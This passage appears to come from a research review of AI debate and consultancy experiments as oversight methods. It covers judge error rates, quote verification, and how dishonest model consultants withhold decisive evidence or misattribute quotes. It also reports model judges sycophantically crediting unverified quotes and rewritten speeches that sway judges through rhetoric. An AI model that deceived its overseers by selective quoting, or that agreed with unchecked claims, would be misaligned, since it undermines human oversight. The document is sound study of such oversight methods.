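| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Expert with the right answer used evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
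| Judge was inattentive | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Judge followed a wrong intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Debater with the right answer didn't respond properly to the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Session was confusing | 4% | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

Each group also had labels of its own:

| Cause | Study | Consultancies | Debates |
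|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stopped after one round | 2023 | 8% | 25% |
| Judge misread the question | 2023 | 4% | 17% |
| Question was flawed | 2023 | 4% | 13% |
| Judge relied on superficial behavior | 2023 | 8% | 13% |
| Judge stopped right after switching answers | 2023 | 4% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 2023 | 8% | 8% |
| Honest expert said something false and got caught | 2023 | 4% | 8% |
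| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 2023 | 0% | 8% |
| Right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes | 2024 | 5% | 26% |
| Judge believed a consultant who had no plausible evidence | 2024 | 14% | – |
| Honest expert didn't address the judge's questions | 2024 | 3% | 5% |
| Judge selected the wrong answer by accident | 2024 | 3% | 4% |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2024 | 4% | 2% |
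| Honest expert used unverified quotes | 2024 | 3% | 0% |

In both studies, judges erred in debates most often because the debater with the right answer used the evidence poorly, and in consultancies most often because they failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

The samples are small, so the difference between 46% and 67% could be due to chance. The 2023 percentages are based on 24 mistaken debates and 25 mistaken consultancies, so 46% is 11 debates. The 2024 percentages are based on about 57 debates and 104 consultancies.

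The researchers also knew the right answers when they assigned the labels. Finding a better line is easy with the whole story at hand, so they may have blamed the choice of quotes in some debates that a good debater would also have lost.

### A better quote from the same scene

In the debate about the visitors in Tangier, the debater with the wrong answer attributed the narrator's speech about thrill tourists to Paul. The opponent correctly objected, but in all three rounds quoted only Paul's speech about researching for a meat trust. Each debater had quoted one genuine speech and made an unsupported claim about who said it.

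The line directly after the narrator's speech would have helped: "Paul frowned. 'That sort of practice could spoil an awful lot of good meat.'" It names Paul, and it shows that he cares about the meat and regards the tourism as someone else's business. It is also three words shorter than the speech the debater kept repeating. Khan and colleagues found that repeating old quotes was a common problem in debates that judges got wrong.

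A debater can also find genuine quotes that support the wrong answer. In "The Avenger", a story from the 2023 debates, a superhumanly logical being named Robert kills a scientist named Peter in the opening scene. The judge had to decide whether Robert feels emotional about the killing or has been completely won over by cold logic. The first answer is correct, and the debater defending it quoted the tear on Robert's cheek. The opponent quoted Robert's remark that something inside him was dead, and a later speech in which he calls himself a being of logic. The opponent had assembled one sentence of that speech, as quoted, from separate highlighted pieces and added the word "would" to join them.

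The judge ended the debate after one round, 70% sure of the wrong answer, and complained that the other side relied on early information. But the question was about the opening scene, so the judge needed early information. In the Pashkov debate, the judge had reached the right answer by preferring later evidence.

Michael and colleagues think mistakes like this would be easy to reduce. They suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first, and again whenever they change their minds.

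### The line the consultant never quoted

In one of the consultancies that Khan and colleagues published, a woman named Matilda is looking for a man named Haron Gorka in Cedar Falls. The judge has to decide why nobody there knows him. The right answer is that he is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant has to argue that he is using a fake name.

The consultant quoted a post office worker who says he doesn't know any Haron Gorka, and a line saying that as far as the townspeople were concerned, no such man existed. The consultant concluded that the name must be false. But these quotes prove only that nobody in town knows him, which is already in the question. They fit both answers equally well, whether he is a visitor from another star or a man with a fake name.

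The judge saw part of the problem and asked whether Gorka might be using an alias because he was an interstellar visitor, a fact the townspeople might not have realized. The consultant replied that nothing in the text suggests they are aware of such a visitor. This doesn't answer the question, since they wouldn't be aware of a visitor who kept his origin secret. The judge then asked for evidence that the name wasn't real, and the consultant repeated that neither the post office nor the police knew it.

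Elsewhere in the story, a character describes centuries of travel to "every habitable star system from our home near Canopus". Khan and colleagues call this the most obvious of many possible quotes supporting the right answer. The judge never saw this quote and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, saying there didn't seem to be any evidence of an interstellar visitor.

This judge drew the wrong conclusion from what the consultant didn't quote. The consultant had no reason to quote evidence of a visitor, so the lack of such a quote was weak evidence that there was no visitor. The consultant would have quoted a line about a false name if the story had one, so the lack of that quote was much stronger evidence that the story had no such line.

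The consultant was also following instructions. Khan and colleagues had told it to choose quotes that helped its own answer more than the other one, and had said its main objective was to win, "not absolute honesty".

Other judges did better by asking for something specific. In another consultancy, the consultant had to argue that a senator had chewed out a man named Conners, which doesn't happen in the story. The judge asked for text that mentioned a senator, then asked whether the story described the confrontation or the consultant had only inferred it. The consultant admitted that the text didn't describe one, and the judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

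In 2023, a judge got a human consultant to reveal a passage that helped the other side. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body is altered to live on another planet, and the consultant was arguing for superhuman powers. The judge asked for the text between two earlier quotes. The passage described a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by becoming changelings, which supported the right answer, but the judge didn't see it until the consultant's sixth turn. Michael and colleagues call this success atypical for a consultancy.

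Questioning a dishonest consultant may be a skill that only some judges have. Khan and colleagues found that judges differed much more in accuracy when the consultant defended a wrong answer than when the consultant was right or had an opponent. But each judge had only about a dozen such sessions, so chance explains some of the variation.

### Answers that are hard to quote

Better quotes won't fix every mistake. Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, and that reaching it required large inferences or guesses in 14%. Since a debate can have both problems, between 26% and 40% of these debates had at least one.

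But few of the questions seem to have been impossible to settle in a debate. Each judge read a new debate, even when several judges had the same question. When Khan and colleagues pooled these judgements, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which leaves one to three of the 47 questions wrong. If the right answer to a question had been impossible to show from the story, most of its judges should have been wrong, and pooling would not have helped.

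Pooling could work by cancelling out careless judging or by giving the debaters several chances to find a good quote. Khan and colleagues do not determine which matters more.

### How judges misread the marks

The judge in the Tangier debate chose the wrong side with 55% confidence, partly because that side's statement was "already fully highlighted as a quote". The other side's quote had the same highlight. The judge took the highlight as support for the claim that Paul was speaking, although it only showed that the words were in the story.

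Model judges sometimes made the opposite mistake and believed quotes that had failed the check. Khan and colleagues call this sycophancy, AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with what people tell it.

According to the paper, the early judge believed verified and unverified quotes equally. The researchers seem to describe a different problem in a short online summary of the work, where they wrote that model judges tended to ignore verified quotes relative to unverified ones. That sounds as if the judges preferred the quotes that had failed verification.

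The experiment with edited tags supports the paper's version. If the judge had preferred unverified quotes, accuracy should have fallen when the researchers marked the wrong side's quotes as unverified, and risen when they marked the right side's. It stayed about the same in both cases. The summary is probably loosely worded, since it also describes the bias as crediting unverified quotes despite warnings.

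The researchers corrected the bias with the stricter instructions described earlier. They also suggest, in their instructions for models that question the experts, pointing out any unverified quotes. In the consultancy about brain implants, the questioning model objected that the consultant had no verified quotes on the subject.

The researchers tested the new instructions by changing all of one debater's quotes at once. The result therefore doesn't show how well the judge evaluates an argument in which three quotes pass and one fails.

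### When an honest quote fails

A judge who distrusts every unverified quote may dismiss real evidence, because the software accepts only exact matches. The consultant in the Gorka case first quoted the line about the police with three dots in place of some words in the middle, so the quote should have failed. In the next turn, the consultant reported the same fact by quoting only the end of the line, which would pass if the story has those words in an unbroken run.

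In the experiment with edited tags, marking the right side's quotes as unverified made the judge with the stricter instructions less accurate. Stricter instructions therefore protect a judge against invented quotes but make copying errors more harmful.

How much a failed quote should count against a debater depends on how often debaters invent them. Suppose that both sides quote equally often and miscopy a share *s* of their quotes, and that the debater with the wrong answer also invents a share *f*. The chance that an unverified quote comes from the wrong side is then:

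(*s* + *f*) ÷ (2*s* + *f*)

Suppose both sides give the same number of quotes and miscopy 5% of them. If the wrong side also invents 5% of its quotes, a quote that fails verification has a 67% chance of coming from that side. If the wrong side invents 20%, the chance is 83%. If neither side invents quotes, the chance is 50%, and a failed check doesn't help the judge tell which side is right.

Failed quotes rarely contributed to human judges' mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that an honest expert's unverified quotes contributed to 3% of the mistaken consultancies, or about three cases, and to none of the mistaken debates. This is partly because GPT-4-Turbo usually copied accurately and the selection among 16 arguments favored those without failed quotes. Debaters that copy less accurately could lose more often because of failed quotes.

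A less strict tool could show the judge the closest passage in the story whenever a quote does not match the text exactly. The judge could then see whether the debater had changed "delicacy" to "luxury" or left out the word "not".

The human debaters in 2023 selected their quotes from the story, so copying errors weren't a problem, but they could still misdescribe the story in their own words. In two of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. Judges usually turned strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers hadn't told them to. Some of these false statements came from misreading the story, but at least one honest debater lied, thinking it would help.

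### Would better debaters prevent these mistakes?

Both groups of researchers find the leading cause of mistakes in debates encouraging, because debaters can learn to choose better quotes. Michael and colleagues expect honest debaters to stop making mistakes as they become more skilled, but they expect dishonest consultants to get better at hiding evidence. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters are what limits the judges' accuracy.

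Suppose that better use of evidence had reversed the result in every debate with that label. In the 2024 study, accuracy would have been:

88% + 0.67 × 12% ≈ 96%

The same calculation for the 2023 study gives an increase from 84% to about 91%. These are upper limits, because many of the debates had other problems too, such as an inattentive judge.

The calculation also assumes that only honest debaters improve, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters probably would too. In the 2024 study, better honest debaters could win back at most eight debates in every hundred. Dishonest debaters would cancel out that gain if they learned to win eight of the 88 they now lose.

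The error analyses can't show how likely this is, because the researchers labelled only the debates that judges got wrong. In some of the other debates, the judge may have been right only because the dishonest debater blundered. Michael and colleagues point out that such blunders are hard to identify. A researcher would have to think of a better dishonest argument, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

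Experiments in which both sides improve together are better evidence. In the tournament between models, more persuasive debaters gained more when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one. But Khan and colleagues found that the 16 candidate arguments varied more in persuasiveness when the debater was defending the wrong answer. Picking the best of them may therefore help a dishonest debater more than an honest one.

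Verified quotes somewhat limit how much a dishonest debater can improve, because the debater can quote only what the author wrote. But the software doesn't check the debater's commentary, so a more skilled debater could still find more convincing ways to claim that Paul said what the narrator said.

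## Does debate help when there is no hidden text to quote?

In most experiments where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone, though there are some exceptions with newer models. These experiments have no hidden passage and no quotes to verify, so they are only indirect evidence about what causes the gain in the story debates.

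### Nine tasks, three with a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. There were three types of task:

- **Hidden article (three tasks):** questions from QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), and very hard science questions with an expert's explanation as the article (GPQA-extractive). Software checked the debaters' quotes.
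- **No hidden text (five tasks):** exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), questions that invite common false beliefs (TruthfulQA), and the same hard science questions without the explanation (GPQA).
- **Images (one task):** college-level questions with pictures that the judge could also see (MMMU).

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the comparison with a judge who answered alone was less favorable:

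| Type of task | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Hidden article | Better than answering without the article, except with Gemma 7B as judge. Worse than answering with the article, for every judge |
| No hidden text | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Images | No significant difference (p = 0.11), with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the only judge |

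For tasks without hidden text, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from them. The researchers conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all. The one favorable result had a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence because a value that low isn't very unusual among several comparisons.

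"Answering alone" means something different in each row. A judge without the article has to guess or rely on general knowledge, while a judge of a mathematics problem already has the whole problem. The closest equivalent in the hidden-article tasks is a judge who reads the article, and debate did worse than that judge too. The results in all three rows are therefore fairly consistent, with debate helping most judges who lacked the information they needed and seldom helping those who had it.

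The debaters' persuasiveness also mattered more when there was a hidden article. On those tasks, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On tasks without hidden text, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information they can't get themselves.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depended on making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its own answer, and compared this with debates where one debater chose and the other had to disagree. On the hidden-article tasks, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with the consultant than with the debate. But when the model chose wrongly, judges were much better at noticing after a debate.

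### Mistakes that better quotes wouldn't fix

In the story debates, the most common cause of mistakes was the honest debater's poor use of evidence. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, none of which had hidden text, and found a different pattern.

Twelve of these were about logic puzzles. In eleven, the judge made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had already correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

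The other twelve debates were about questions from TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. Only one of the twelve was impossible to judge without verified outside information, which is the kind of problem a quote tool can solve.

### The same questions with and without a text

The hard science questions come closest to a controlled comparison, because Kenton and colleagues used them both with and without a hidden article. However, the article explains the correct answer, so the debater defending that answer can quote the solution, while the opponent has to find support for a wrong answer in the same text. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the questions much easier.

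The formula from the earlier worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the right side can quote a decisive line for 90% of questions and the wrong side can quote a misleading one for 5%:

0.5 + (0.90 − 0.05) ÷ 2 = 92.5%

The figure in the earlier example was 75%, for stories with more evenly matched evidence. A debate about an expert's explanation could look very successful because the text heavily favors one side.

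The Wikipedia questions have the opposite weakness. Language models probably know many of the facts already, so hiding the article may not hide much.

### Khan and colleagues' tests without a story

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues spent a few weeks testing debate without hidden text. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten benchmarks. Debate was less accurate than asking GPT-4 directly on every benchmark except TruthfulQA.

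The comparison somewhat disadvantaged debate, because Khan and colleagues compared it with the best of several ways of asking GPT-4 directly. Some of these would have scored higher than others by luck, so picking the best gave direct questioning an advantage.

GPT-4 could also answer more than 70% of the questions in these benchmarks without help. The researchers therefore tried GPQA, where it scored below 40%. Debate didn't help there either, apparently because the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case. They also tried GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, and found no improvement on tasks such as MMLU.

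Another problem was that the debaters tended to concede when they had to defend a falsehood. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project with a similar problem. People with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from models that either debated each other or argued for a single answer. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

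Without a story to quote selectively, a debater on the wrong side has to invent a flawed proof or a false fact. If the debater gives up, the judge may choose correctly, but that result is little evidence of how debate would work against a determined liar.

When Khan and colleagues presented their results on an online forum, a commenter objected that the abstract was too general in claiming that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions. The commenter wanted it to specify that the results came from the QuALITY dataset, with debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. The commenter wrote that readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case where debate works, not that they had picked an interesting task and debate had worked on it.

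Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, agreed to qualify the abstract. He thought that debate mostly adds noise when the judge would do well alone, and that when the judge would do badly, debaters based on the same model can't make good arguments either. He didn't think a few weeks of failed attempts were strong evidence against debate. He would think less of debate if a future model much better than GPT-4 debated before a GPT-4 judge, on tasks where the two models differed greatly, and the judge still didn't improve on its own answers.

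### Stronger debaters and weaker judges in 2026

Elasky and colleagues tested pairs of newer models on code and logic. In their most unequal pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. This is close to the gap Valentine had in mind, although the judge graded a proposed solution instead of choosing between two answers.

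One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves the problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, then decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge sees only the solution, or the solution and the proposer's defense of it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems to these tests. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1, while one who approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are correct.

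| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution alone | With proposer's defense | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
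| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate was significantly better than the one-sided defense in five of the eight rows, with gains of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

Comparing debate with the solution alone comes closer to testing whether debate helps at all, and only four rows show a clear improvement. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did worse after seeing the proposer's defense, and debate only brought it back to its level with the solution alone.

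These four rows are still the best evidence that debate can help a weaker model when there is no hidden information and there are no verified quotes. But the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so neither had to defend a wrong answer. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments wrote that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that checks answers with extra help. The researchers accepted that their version isn't adversarial.

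Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's.

A judge could also match the critic's score by copying its verdict, and the researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from this. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the difference may arise because the questions critics get wrong are harder. Still, a judge who relies on the critic's verdict needs an honest critic, whereas the quote tool in the story debates gives the judge something to rely on even when a debater is dishonest.

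The debate format also seems to matter. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Both debaters chose their own positions, and judges tended to accept a plausible argument even when both sides were wrong.

### Questions about science, with people as judges

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), without giving either side a hidden text. Each judge chose between two statements, read a three-round debate about them and chose again.

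Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In a separate group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The percentages for debate come from 92 people, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be from about 47% to 68%. The group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the 16-point rise may reflect an unlucky start. But when Carro and colleagues included people who would later discuss their debate in a group, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which makes a real benefit more likely.

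The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The first five models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had more room, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing with debate. Kenton and colleagues also found that, when there was no hidden text, their smallest judge did worse with debate than alone.

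In the same experiment, the researchers instructed some judges to start with a true or false general belief about the topic, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but GPT-5.2 no longer improved significantly. Low initial accuracy therefore leaves room for debate to help but doesn't guarantee that it will.

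### Sources and stories without checked quotes

Two other experiments let the debaters use material that the judge hadn't read, apparently without software to verify quotes.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, copies of GPT-4o argued over claims about COVID-19. The debaters had to cite the sources they received, but a citation doesn't show that quoted words are genuine.

The experiment had 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time.

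Debate's final lead over consultancy was ten points, the same as in the main story experiments with human judges. This suggests that an opponent can help people even if no software checks the quotes. But people already know something about COVID-19, and may recognise a false claim about masks more easily than one about a story they have never read. The lead was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, for sceptical judges.

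*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories that the judges hadn't read. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers told both models not to invent facts.

They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Across 369 judges, the rewrites shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so typical rhetoric might have less effect.

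This experiment doesn't show whether debate helped, because everyone in it read a debate. It does show that persuasive wording can change verdicts when the facts of the story stay the same, and a quote tool wouldn't prevent this.

### Two changes at once

Taking away the hidden text removes both the debaters' extra knowledge and the verified quotes. If debate then helps less, either could be the reason. The difference has two parts:

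difference = (gain with a hidden text and verified quotes − gain with a hidden text but no verified quotes) + (gain with a hidden text but no verified quotes − gain with neither)

Comparing story debates with mathematics debates gives only the total of two effects. One is what verified quotes add when the judge can't read the text, and the other is the effect of the knowledge gap without those quotes.

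Suppose debate adds 28 points to a judge's accuracy when there is a hidden story and verified quotes, and 2 points on questions with neither. These two measurements don't show how much of the 26-point difference comes from the verified quotes. The quotes would account for 3 of those points if debate about the story still added 25 points without verified quotes, but for 23 if it added only 5.

Khan and colleagues' test without the quote tool suggests that the first part isn't zero, at least for a model judge, but it didn't measure the second part.

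The experiments also differ in subject, difficulty and how much room the judge has to improve, so the weak results on mathematics and exam questions don't prove that the story debates succeeded because of their quotes.

The science questions that Kenton and colleagues used both ways could provide a better test. Researchers would run the same questions with the same judges in three versions: without a text, with a hidden text but no quote tool, and with both. They could then measure the effects of the text and the quote tool separately. The text should be something like a textbook chapter, with material that both debaters can use, rather than an explanation of the correct answer.
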